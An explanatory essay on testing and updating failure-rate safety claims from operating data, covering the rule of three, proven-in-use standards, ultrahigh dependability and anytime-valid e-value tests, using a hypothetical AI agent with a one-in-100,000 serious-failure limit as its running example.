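# Updating statistical safety claims from field data with anytime-valid tests

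## Safety claims, operating evidence and the terms used here

A safety claim is a stated limit on how often a system fails in a specified harmful way under specified conditions. One of the strictest, in civil aviation, is that the probability of a catastrophic failure should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Researchers argued in the 1990s that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate this before an aircraft entered service, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recount in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). Developers still make such claims before release, based on design analysis, tests and simulation. Once the system is in use, its record of successes and failures provides further evidence. With the right statistical methods, an operator can use that record to strengthen the claim, keep it current or withdraw it.

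The claim is normally part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and AI developers have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. Its sketch for a general-purpose AI model has a numerical objective, under which the risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

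A failure-rate claim is usually one branch of such an argument. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the top claim is that a neural network is sufficiently safe, and a reliability goal supports it. The developer then has to choose a measure of reliability, set a required value and explain how to gain confidence in it. Statistics helps with the last step, but someone still has to argue that the listed failures are the ones that matter and that the failure-rate limit is low enough.

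Sources disagree somewhat about how long a safety case should remain in use. Buhl and colleagues present it mainly as a document for a large decision, such as whether to deploy, though their sketch requires the developer to write a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI literature focuses too much on release, whereas in the defence sector the safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a use between these two, in which an incident team rereads the case written for release after someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards.

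For numerical claims, Feakins and colleagues have the stronger argument, because most of the relevant evidence does not exist on release day. A test of 1,000 tasks without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, as calculated below. A claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 is 300 times lower, and only operation or a very large test can provide enough evidence to support it.

### The running example and its vocabulary

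A hypothetical AI agent handles 1,000,000 tasks a month, or about 33,000 a day. Before release, its developer claimed that serious failures, such as permanently deleting a customer's records or paying the wrong account, occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. At exactly that rate, the agent would produce about ten serious failures a month.

Each task is a demand, which is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. For a driverless car, a demand might be a trip or a mile. Exposure is the amount of operation observed, counted in demands, hours or miles, so the agent has an exposure of 1,000,000 tasks after its first month. The failure rate is the probability of failure per demand or, for systems that run continuously, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The limit is the highest failure rate the safety claim allows.

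Deciding what counts as one demand takes care. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that a demand on a chatbot may be a single question and answer or a whole billing dispute spread over several turns, and that the assessor must decide in advance how to score a conversation that the customer abandons. A demand is harder to define for agents. Zhao leaves a full treatment to future research but suggests that the unit may have to be a complete mission, with explicit rules for when it ends and what resets afterwards, and that harmful side effects should count even if the final answer looks correct. Under this rule, a task in which the example agent pays the wrong account is a failure even if the agent then finishes its job.

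A failure is also different from a fault, which is a defect in the design. Zhao describes Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Counts of faults found and fixed are therefore weak evidence about a failure rate without data on how often use triggers each fault.

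How often use triggers a fault depends on the operational profile, the mix of conditions and inputs that the system meets in use. Write P(x) for the share of demands of type x, and f(x) for the probability that a demand of that type ends in failure. The failure rate is then

p = Σ P(x) · f(x), summed over all types of demand.

Suppose that 1% of the agent's tasks involve payments, that 1 payment task in 2,000 goes seriously wrong, and that no other task does. The overall rate is 1 in 200,000, half the limit. If payments grow to 3% of the tasks, the rate rises to 3 in 200,000 and the claim is false, even though the agent hasn't changed. The same effect appears in published scores. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user would see about 87% correct answers if 90% of their questions were like the easier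 set and 10% like the harder one, and about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

### Why no failures does not mean a failure rate of zero

If the agent's first days pass without a serious failure, the usual estimate of its failure rate, failures divided by tasks, is zero, which is almost certainly too optimistic. Surgeons have met the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded those reporting zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations that a complication absent from one series can still occur in the next.

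A clean record supports a one-sided confidence bound, which is an upper estimate of the failure rate. The procedure that computes it gives a value below the true rate in at most a stated fraction of cases, 5% for a 95% bound. No lower bound is needed because it is not a safety problem if the agent fails less often than claimed.

The calculation for zero failures is short. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance that n tasks all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less plausible a clean record becomes. The 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

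(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in medicine in 1983. For p = 1 in 100,000, n ≈ 300,000 (299,572 without the rounding), and the example agent completes that many tasks in nine days. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as −ln(α)/n, where α is the permitted chance of error. At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6, so the agent needs about 460,000 clean tasks, which takes it about two weeks.

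The 95% describes the procedure. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a failure, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. This does not mean that this particular agent has a 95% probability of meeting its limit. Calculating that probability also requires an assumption, made before seeing the data, about how likely different failure rates are.

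Good agents can also often fail a test that requires a clean record. An agent with half the permitted failure rate completes 300,000 tasks without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails the test about one time in four. A longer test can allow some failures. If the operator fixes the sample at 1,000,000 tasks beforehand, the 95% bound stays below the limit with up to four serious failures. One early failure does not refute the claim either, because an agent exactly at its limit has roughly a 10% chance of failing at least once in its first 10,000 tasks, which take seven hours.

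So a wide range of results neither supports nor refutes a claim. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a support chatbot must have a serious-failure probability below 2.5%, and testing yields an estimate of 1.8% with a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. This evidence does not justify acceptance, but it also does not show that the chatbot exceeds the limit.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as the best guess, which people sometimes do to be safe, can backfire once the figure enters further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds. For example, suppose the agent's developer tracks ten kinds of serious failure and sees none of any kind in 300,000 tasks. Each kind has a bound of 1 in 100,000, and adding them up gives 1 in 10,000. But the total count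 is also zero, so the bound on all serious failures together is still 1 in 100,000, a tenth of that sum.

### Four conditions behind the 300,000 tasks

The calculation holds if:

1. The system stays the same throughout. For a language model, Zhao counts the weights, system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing as parts of the system, so a change to any of them can leave the old record describing an agent that no longer exists.
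2. The operational profile stays the same, and tasks arrive as independent draws from it. Bishop and colleagues give the example of summer driving, which is a poor sample for predictions about winter.
3. Every failure reaches the record. If half of the agent's serious failures go unnoticed, a clean record over 300,000 tasks supports a limit of only 1 in 50,000.
4. Nobody chose the sample size by looking at the data. Imagine an operator who restarts the count after every failure and announces success at the first clean run of 300,000. An agent exactly at its limit will pass, on average, after 1.9 million tasks, or in just under two months. One that fails twice as often as claimed will pass too; it takes about twenty months.

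Bishop and colleagues regard independence as a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare, even though one trip resembles the next. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. For software that serves many users at once, Zhao's caution seems wiser. Suppose the agent's failures come in batches of 50, because every task that uses a broken tool fails until someone notices. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, one batch then occurs per 5 million tasks on average, and the chance of seeing no failures in 300,000 tasks is 94%, rather than the 5% expected if failures were independent. A clean record of that length would therefore provide almost no evidence for the limit.

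An agent in service can easily break all four conditions within a month, so the later sections drop them one by one. Engineering standards have long covered operating histories, and their strict rules are meant to enforce the conditions. E-values, a measure of evidence that an operator may check at any time, remove the need to fix the sample size in advance. Changes in the system, changes in its use and missing failure reports each need separate treatment.

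### Claims about the past, the present and the future

"The agent completed 300,000 tasks without a serious failure" is a historical statement that needs no statistics if the records are complete. A bound on the running-average rate, which is the failure probability averaged over those tasks, requires statistical inference but still concerns past operation.

The current failure rate can differ from the running average. Suppose an agent failed at a rate of 1 in 200,000 for its first 900,000 tasks, and then an update raised the rate to 1 in 20,000 for the next 100,000. The expected number of failures over the million tasks is 9.5, so the average rate is just under the limit of 1 in 100,000, but the current rate is five times the limit. An operator can treat the average as the current rate only if the system and its operational profile have not changed.

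Bishop and colleagues argue that people really want to know the probability of any accident over some coming period, such as a fleet's next year on the road. They treat the failure rate as a mathematical detail in working that out. If the agent fails at half its permitted rate, its safety claim is true, but the probability of at least one serious failure next month is still above 99%. For a 95% chance of a month without one, the rate would have to be about 1 in 19.5 million, nearly 200 times lower than the claimed limit. A prediction is also valid only if the system and its use stay the same for the whole period it covers. For driverless cars under rapid development, Bishop and colleagues expect that to hold only for the short stretches between upgrades, unless the developer can show that each upgrade leaves the car at least as safe as before.

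## Proven-in-use arguments and how much operation they need

In a proven-in-use argument, a supplier uses a component's recorded operating history as evidence that it is reliable enough. This allows the supplier to reuse software that nobody developed to a safety standard. For example, a company that has sold the same industrial temperature sensor for ten years may have poor records of how it wrote the software but excellent records of how the sensors behaved, so it would use the operating records in place of the development records.

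IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical or programmable equipment, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. It ranks these functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest, and gives each level a band of permitted failure rates. Annex D to part 7 suggests how much failure-free operation would justify each level for existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table and notes that the annex is only informative. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) is intended as a more helpful replacement for the annex, and its figures are ten times smaller. The two sets of figures compare as follows at 95% confidence.

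| Level | Failure limit per demand | Clean demands, Annex D | Clean demands, Ladkin and Littlewood | Failure limit per hour | Clean hours, Annex D | Clean hours, Ladkin and Littlewood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 300 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 30 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 30 million |
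| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 300 million |

All of these numbers come from the rule of three. They differ because each level covers a range of failure probabilities. SIL 3, for instance, runs from 1 failure in 10,000 demands up to 1 in 1,000. The annex requires enough operation to support the lower end of the range, while Ladkin and Littlewood require only enough for the upper end. Statistically, a SIL 3 claim needs only the upper end, so the annex in effect adds a tenfold margin. That margin seems sensible given how often the assumptions fail.

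The example agent is not a SIL 4 system, even though its 300,000 clean tasks match the annex's figure for SIL 4. The per-demand limits suit functions that act occasionally, like a reactor shutdown. The agent handles about 1,400 tasks an hour, so at its claimed limit it would fail about 0.014 times an hour, which is 1,400 times the hourly limit for SIL 1.

The figures depend on the same conditions as the agent's 300,000 clean tasks, including an unchanged system, an unchanged operational profile and complete failure records. Daniels and Tudor add that the hardware must stay the same, and Ladkin and Littlewood want the records to include even failures that another failure has masked. The standard is looser about the profile. According to Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, part 3 of the 2010 edition requires only that the new use be "sufficiently similar" to the old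 one.

Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 26262. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists the proven-in-use argument among the subjects of part 8, along with the qualification of software and hardware components. Part 10 (ISO, 2012) includes an example that defines the candidate component, analyses changes and then covers the target values.

### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

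Three billion hours is 342,000 years of continuous operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the consequences of requirements of this kind, using civil aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours as their main example. They did not think the limit excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But that fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in its lifetime, and the rule of three requires thirty times as many failure-free hours.

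Their own calculation is Bayesian and more lenient. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, t₀ hours without a failure give a probability of

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

that the system will survive a further t hours. When t equals t₀, this is one half. A system must therefore run for a billion hours without failing just to make it an even bet that it will run for a billion more. An observer who wants even odds on a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have more or less believed in the million from the start.

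Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year. Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or roughly one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, a single test unit would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 units the wait would still be 114 years, and they doubted that more than ten would usually be affordable. Even after such a wait, a test that stops at the first failure has a high chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one.

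Some systems can be tested faster than they operate, because their inputs arrive more slowly than a computer can process them. A flight-control program takes in new data about ten times a second, and a computer needs about as long to process it, so the test has to run in real time. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test shrinks to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it takes 16 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible since their first paper. They add that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

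In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other kinds of evidence could close the gap. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should give the eleventh a probability of 11/12 of being sufficiently reliable, which leaves an 8% chance that it falls short. Redundancy can help, but separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so one cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all of this evidence with a long test without failures would strengthen the case, but by far too little to close the gap.

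Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed ceiling on what anyone can demonstrate, though people often cite their 1993 paper for one, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The failure rate a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Nine days of operation can support the example agent's limit of 1 in 100,000, but a limit of one in a billion tasks would take 250 years.

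Regulators have responded in different ways. The aviation software standard DO-178C, as Daniels and Tudor quote it, gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development metrics, because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence. Certification relies on prescribed development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected to this approach in an earlier edition, because it required a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that could not establish it. They were more sympathetic to British nuclear guidelines of the time, which did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms. The nuclear policy seems better where it is possible, because it limits the claim for each part to what testing can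 establish.

### The same calculation for cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than the average American driver does. This figure follows from the rule of three and a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

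Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that the RAND calculation assumes a constant rate, which requires a finished car in unchanging conditions. Developers update their cars while they test them, so even the twelve and a half years may not apply to any one version.

The mileage is also enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the same confidence requires about 435 million miles, and with ten deaths, about 1.6 billion. Each of these figures holds for a mileage chosen in advance. Deaths are likely even if the cars are good, since cars exactly as safe as the average driver would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles.

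A developer who hopes to pass therefore needs either cars that are clearly safer than human drivers or a lot of driving. If the cars have half the human death rate, the test has to cover about 1.8 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that they are safer than the average driver. If they are only 20% safer, it has to cover about 13.2 billion. Over that distance, average drivers would cause about 144 deaths and the driverless cars about 115. Chance typically moves counts of this size by 11 or 12 in either direction, so a gap of 29 is barely convincing. Halving the improvement to 10% roughly quadruples the mileage, because the gap shrinks in proportion to the improvement, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of deaths.

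The goal may be stricter than matching the average driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest one death in 10 billion miles as a likely target, which would take 30 billion miles without a death to demonstrate. They try to reduce the miles needed by using what engineers knew about the car before it went on the road.

### How far to trust an operating history

The best reason for using field evidence is that systems meet conditions their designers did not think of. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The program had no use for location data, and the developer had deliberately avoided the dependency. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Reasoning from the developer's account of the design would not have revealed this problem. Years of operation would not have revealed it either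 if every site had good reception, because an operating history is evidence only about the kinds of conditions that occurred during it.

Software does not wear out, and given the same inputs in the same state, it either always works or always fails. Some engineers reject the whole approach for this reason. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that software fails systematically, but reply that nobody knows when the next input that triggers a failure will arrive, and the failure rate measures that uncertainty. This seems right as long as the inputs arrive more or less at random.

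Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. It starts running on 1 March 2016 and completes 35,040 clean hours before it fails on leap day in 2020. For a single copy, those hours support a limit of only about 1 failure in 12,000 hours, and one failure after four years is consistent with that limit. With a thousand copies, the 35 million clean hours appear to support a limit of 1 failure in 12 million hours, but then all thousand copies fail on the same day. Operators usually reach large exposures by adding copies, which all encounter the same dates at the same time.

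A fixed-length test can allow for some failures, as the agent's million-task test does with four. So they go too far when they also object that the mathematical models require a run without failures and that any failure sends the operator back to the start. The count does have to restart when someone changes the software to fix a fault.

It is harder to know whether the old use resembles the new one. Ladkin (2013) gives an invented example. A supplier's hundred sensors, all with the same software version, have run for a year without failing, for a total of over half a million hours, which comfortably supports SIL 1. The supplier then has to switch to a new model of an auxiliary chip, whose maker has documented that it executes every instruction as the old one did. The next customer's plant reaches extreme heat and humidity for a few hours every day. Earlier plants reached such conditions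 only when something had gone wrong, and then they shut down, which reset the software. In the harsher conditions the new chips raise more error signals, sometimes four at once, and the third such burst overflows the memory that holds the error log. The sensor now fails about every two weeks, 300 times as often as SIL 1 permits. Because the logging code failed, the supplier can't be sure that the log recorded the failure.

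No individual step was careless, and an assessor had judged the two uses sufficiently similar. Ladkin concludes that the new inputs must have the same distribution as the old ones. He and Littlewood defend this rule with the example of a program in which a rare combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurs in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in the new application, the program will fail there, even though the two uses differ in only one input.

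Ladkin and Littlewood apply the rule most forcefully to operating systems, for which a client might claim SIL 3 on the basis of 100 million failure-free hours. They treat everything that happens between start-up and shutdown as a single input, and such a sequence is unlikely ever to recur. They infer that the numbers would be valid only if exactly the same sequences appeared in the new use. This is stricter than the statistics require, because the new sequences need only come from the same population as the old ones, just as a pollster's second sample need not contain the same people as the first. But nobody has a practical way to show that an operating system in a new machine will draw its inputs from the old population, so their scepticism about the 100 million hours still seems justified. Yet Ladkin (2015) observes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*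 that Annex D describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

The conditions are easiest to meet for simple functions that start from the same state each time. Ladkin and Littlewood mention nuclear protection systems that act over a short period and then reset. An agent that starts every task fresh resembles these systems more than an agent that carries memory from task to task does.

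Strict rules for operating histories can also reward the wrong supplier. In the sensor story, the company repairs its software, analyses the new version thoroughly and collects another half a million failure-free hours. A new customer then asks for SIL 2, which requires 3 million hours, and the company tells them to come back in two or three years. The customer instead buys from a competitor that keeps far fewer records but has followed the development practices IEC 61508 recommends. That satisfies the standard, because its numerical limits apply to complete safety functions and random hardware failures, and it sets no explicit figure for software.

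## Testing a failure rate continuously with e-values

A supplier who needs 3 million failure-free hours will check its records before the three years are over, and the operator of the example agent can check its failure count every minute. The calculations so far do not allow for repeated checks, because they assume that someone fixed the amount of operation in advance and looked at the data only once, at the end.

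The earlier example of an operator who restarts the count after every failure, until 300,000 tasks in a row are clean, shows the danger. To find the average wait, write W(n) for the average number of tasks until the first run of n clean ones. The agent must first complete a run of n − 1, which takes W(n − 1) tasks on average, and then attempt one more. With probability p that task fails, and the whole wait begins again:

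W(n) = W(n − 1) + 1 + p · W(n)

Since W(0) = 0, the solution is

W(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

For an agent exactly at its limit, p is 1 in 100,000 and (1 − p)⁻ⁿ is about 20.1, so W is about 1.9 million tasks. By then the agent has had 19 serious failures on average. Every agent that can complete a task eventually passes this test, so a pass shows little more than that the operator kept testing long enough.

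Even if the operator counts every failure, recalculating the ordinary 95% bound after every task can still pass an agent that should not pass. The bound falls below the limit if there are no failures in the first 300,000 tasks, at most one in the first 474,000, at most two in the first 630,000, and so on. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at each of these points, but about a 12% chance of passing at one or more of them within the first month. If the checks never stop, it is certain to pass eventually.

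Other tests have the same problem. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of two groups that did not differ, checked the results of each study 100 times, and stopped at the first one significant at the 5% level. They found a spurious difference in 37.6% of the studies. An e-value procedure with the same 100 checks did so in 2.2%.

### Betting against an unsafe rate

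An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The easiest way to construct one is to bet against the hypothesis. The agent's operator hopes to show that the failure rate is below the limit, so the operator bets against the hypothesis that the rate is at or above the limit.

The operator starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a number b between 0 and 1, which expresses the failure rate they are betting on as a fraction of the limit p₀. After each clean task, the capital is multiplied by (1 − b·p₀)/(1 − p₀), which is slightly more than 1. After each failure it is multiplied by b. If the true rate is exactly p₀, the expected multiplier is

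(1 − p₀) · (1 − b·p₀)/(1 − p₀) + p₀ · b = 1

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, failures come more often and the operator loses money on average. Either way the expected capital is at most 1, which makes the capital an e-value.

A process like this is called a martingale because its expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened so far. If the expected next value can also be lower, the process is a supermartingale. The operator's capital is also an e-process, which is an e-value that can be updated as data arrive and read at any stopping time. A stopping time is a moment chosen by a rule that does not use future data. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) describes e-processes that are not supermartingales but never exceed a suitable one, though testing a failure rate does not need them.

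After n tasks with k failures, the capital is very nearly

E = bᵏ · e^((1 − b)·m)

where m = n·p₀ is the number of failures that an agent exactly at the limit would be expected to have. After the agent's first month, m is 10. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, derive the same formula for events in continuous time. They wanted to find out as early as possible whether a software change had increased customer support calls or crash reports.

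Suppose the operator bets that the failure rate is a tenth of the limit, so b = 0.1. Each clean task then raises the capital by about nine parts in a million, and the capital reaches 20 after 333,000 clean tasks, or ten days. A failure cuts the capital to a tenth, and the agent needs about 256,000 more clean tasks to recover.

### Why 20 is enough at any time

A capital of 20 supports the claim with a 5% chance of error because of an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. To see why it holds, suppose that the agent's true rate is at the limit or above it, and that the operator will stop when the capital reaches 20, or after N tasks if it has not done so by then. Every bet is fair or unfavourable, and no rule for when to quit can turn a series of such bets into a profitable one, so the expected capital on stopping is still at most 1. The capital is never negative, and whenever it has reached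 20 the operator holds at least 20. Therefore

20 × P(the capital reaches 20 within N tasks) ≤ 1

and the probability is at most 5%. Since this is true for every N, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5% as well. Van Meer and Koning (2025), in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, put the inequality in gambling terms: the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is no more than one half.

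The operator can therefore stop for any reason, such as a deadline, a customer's question or a promising graph. Announcing success requires an e-value of at least 20, and if the failure rate is actually too high, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A threshold of 100 lowers that limit to 1%.

The clean-run test had the same flaw. Each time the agent failed, the operator in effect lost the whole stake, then put in a new one without counting the loss.

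The proof assumes that, if the hypothesis is true, each task fails with a probability of at least the limit, whatever happened before it. When a broken tool causes failures in batches, the probability between batches is far lower, and the capital can grow even though the average rate is too high. A rate that drifts over time needs separate treatment. E-values also cannot correct for an altered system, a new operational profile or missing failure reports.

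### Choosing the bet

The 5% guarantee holds for every bet, but the time it takes to support a true claim varies widely between bets. The table compares four bets for the example agent. The last column is for an agent that fails at half its permitted rate.

| Bet, as a fraction of the limit | Clean tasks needed to reach 20 | Extra tasks needed per failure | E-value after 1,000,000 tasks with 3 failures | Chance of reaching 20 in the first month at half the limit |
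|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | Never recovers | 0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 333,000 | 256,000 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 428,000 | 172,000 | 30 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 599,000 | 139,000 | 19 | 21% |

Betting on a failure rate of zero is equivalent to the rule of three. It needs the fewest clean tasks, but the first failure permanently reduces the capital to zero. Betting on a tenth of the limit avoids this and needs only 33,000 more clean tasks.

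Keeping a test valid at every moment makes it harder for an agent to pass, as the month with three failures shows. A test with its sample fixed at 1,000,000 tasks passes the agent with up to four failures. After three failures, the bet on a tenth of the limit ends the month at 8, below the required 20, although the operator could have stopped earlier if it had reached 20 during the month. The bet on 0.3 ends at 30, which is enough. With four failures, the fixed test still passes the agent, but even the best bet chosen in hindsight gives only 10. The fixed test also passes 44% of agents that fail at half the permitted rate, compared with 38% for the best bet in the table.

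The fixed test is more powerful because it uses its whole 5% chance of error on a single look, while the e-value must spread the same 5% over an unlimited number of looks. But an operator with an e-value of 8 can keep testing, and if no more failures occur, the e-value will reach 20 after another 100,000 tasks, or three days. An operator who fails the fixed test can't extend it without losing the 5% limit on error.

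A bet that is too bold can lose capital even when the system is safe. With b = 0.1, the logarithm of the capital rises on average only if the true failure rate is below about 39% of the limit. An agent at half its limit satisfies the claim, but about half of such agents would never reach the threshold of 20 with this bet. If the logarithm of the capital does rise on average, the expected wait is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by that average rise per task. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) makes this rule precise for tests of this kind. For an agent at half its limit, the wait is about 2.0 million tasks with b = 0.5 and 3.1 million with b = 0.3.

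The average wait is shortest if the operator bets on the true rate. In the table, however, a bet on 0.3 has a better chance than a bet on 0.5 of succeeding within the first month, because the e-value for 0.5 grows too slowly to make use of an early stretch without failures. Brannath and Fischer warn that the usual recommendation, to maximise the average growth of the e-value's logarithm, assumes that testing may continue indefinitely. An operator with a deadline should instead calculate the chance of success by that date.

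Operators who do not know which bet to choose can split their capital. With half on 0.1 and half on 0.3, the total is the average of two e-values, which is also an e-value. It is never less than half of what the better bet alone would give. With this split, the agent needs 366,000 clean tasks to reach 20. After a month with three failures, the total is 18.9, and it reaches 20 after about 8,000 more clean tasks. To test whether a success rate beats a baseline, *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) considers an even spread over every rate above the baseline. For the agent, the equivalent is an even spread over all failure rates below the limit, which needs 451,000 clean tasks and gives 13 after the month with three failures. A few well-chosen bets seem preferable when the developer has some idea of how safe the system is.

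The operator has to choose each bet before seeing the results it applies to. Suppose the operator instead waits until the end of the month, sees three failures and picks 0.3 because that bet would have done best. If the operator picks the best bet this way for any count, the expected "capital" is about 3.4 when the agent is exactly at its limit, so the game is no longer fair and the 5% guarantee is lost. The operator can still learn from past results, because each bet only has to be fair given what has already happened. For instance, the operator may lower b after a good first week, as long as the new value applies only to later tasks.

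Learning in this way loses some power. Van Meer and Koning compared a version of their test that was given the size of the effect in advance with one that had to estimate it along the way, and the first version detected the effect sooner. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, showed how much power a poorly chosen bet can lose by simulating trials of a treatment that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%. The best bet detected the benefit in 72% of trials, while a bet about a third as large detected it in only 12%. The false positive rate stayed below the permitted 2.5% for every bet they tried.

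### Supporting a claim and raising an alarm

The test so far is meant to show that the agent is safe enough. A low e-value in it doesn't show that the agent is unsafe, just as a gambler's losses don't prove that the opposite bet would have won. To raise an alarm, the operator needs a second test, in which the null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or below the limit and the operator bets that it is higher.

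Suppose the second bet is that the failure rate is three times the limit. Each failure then triples the capital, and each clean task reduces it by about two parts in 100,000. Three failures in the first 15,000 tasks, or eleven hours, are enough to bring the capital to 20. If the agent's failure rate is five times the limit from the start, the alarm goes off after about three days on average. If the claim is true, the chance of the alarm ever going off is at most 5%.

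Often neither test reaches a conclusion, so the claim is neither supported nor refuted. For example, an agent that has ten serious failures in its first month, exactly as many as the limit predicts, has an e-value of 0.006 in the first test with a bet of 0.3 and 0.0001 in the second. If the agent's failure rate stays exactly at the limit, neither test is likely ever to reach a conclusion.

The two tests can use different thresholds because their errors have different consequences. If the operator wrongly announces that the agent is safe, customers may lose their records or money, while a false alarm might mean a few days' investigation. The operator can therefore reasonably require an e-value of 100 before strengthening the claim, but investigate at 20 or even 10.

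Many monitoring methods test only in the second direction. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) proposes one-sided tests that reject overconfident forecasts, such as a robot's estimates of its own position, but accept cautious ones. Valentin argues that engineers need a pass or fail result with a controlled rate of false rejections. Controlling that rate protects adequate systems, but a bad system can also pass if there are few data. A safety case should therefore count a pass as support for the claim only if it also shows that the test would probably have detected a breach.

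### From tests to confidence sequences

A test of one limit gives the operator no figure for how safe the agent is. To get one, they can run the same test on every possible limit at once and report the highest failure rate that it has not yet ruled out. Repeating this after each task produces a confidence sequence, a series of confidence bounds that all hold at once with the stated probability. For a bet of b times each possible limit, the 95% upper bound after n tasks with k failures is

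U = (ln 20 + k · ln(1/b)) / ((1 − b) · n)

With b = 0.1, the upper bound is (3.33 + 2.56k)/n. With no failures, an operator who wants to look at any time therefore gets 3.33/n instead of the rule of three's 3/n, and each failure adds 2.56/n. With b = 0.3, the bound is (4.28 + 1.72k)/n, which is looser with no failures but tighter after two or more.

After the month with three failures, the second formula gives an upper bound of 0.94 in 100,000, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary bound for a single planned look. If the failure rate is constant, the operator may keep the lowest bound reached so far, because the confidence level applies to all the bounds at once.

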